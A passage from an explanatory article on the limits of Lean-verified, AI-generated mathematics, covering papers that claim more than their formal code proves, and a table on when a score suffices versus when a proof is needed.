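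A paper can also claim more than its Lean code proves. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI's December 2026 papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture also go beyond what Lean checked. They claim that infinitely many "exotic" four-dimensional spheres exist, but the Lean proof covers only one counterexample to the conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of the website's own 26 Lean files. Six checkers accepted all of them, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

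A Lean proof also does not confirm the argument in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the proof in the text. If the formal statement is correct, the theorem still holds, but a reader cannot rely on the written argument just because Lean accepted a different one. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so translation into Lean will always need some human judgement.

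A failed search for a proof usually does not show whether a statement is true. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the published results into 372 groups. Roughly nine out of ten problems therefore had no published result, and a reader cannot tell whether those conjectures are false or just hard. For Datalog and EL, however, a complete reasoner can show that a statement does not follow and supply evidence for that answer. In the family example, the five facts in the closure form a logical model in which ancestor(Cleo, Ann) is false, and a program can confirm this by checking 36 rule instances.

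### When a score suffices and when to require a proof

The choice depends mainly on what an error would cost and on whether a proof can exist at all.

| Situation | What to require | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting missing facts or axioms to an editor | A score | The suggestions do not follow from the knowledge base, so they have no proof; a bad one only costs the editor time |
| Choosing which rule a prover should try next | A score | A poor choice slows the search but cannot make a conclusion invalid |
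| Answering thousands of queries inside another learning program | A score, plus a symbolic reasoner's answers on a random sample | Single errors matter little, and the sample gives the error rate for these particular queries |
| Drawing conclusions from facts that a network read from images or text | A proof, plus a probability for each uncertain fact | Valid steps do not correct a misread image |
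| Adding a conclusion to a knowledge base that others will use | A proof | One false statement can support many false conclusions |
| Making a decision that nobody can reverse, such as giving a drug that may be unsafe for the patient | A proof, plus an expert's review of its premises | High average accuracy does not show that this answer is right |
| Relying on the answer "this does not follow" | A logical model in which the statement is false, or a complete reasoner's answer | A low score or a failed search is inconclusive |
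| Publishing a mathematical theorem | A proof that several checkers accept, plus a human reading of the formal statement | The checkers cannot tell whether the statement is the intended one |
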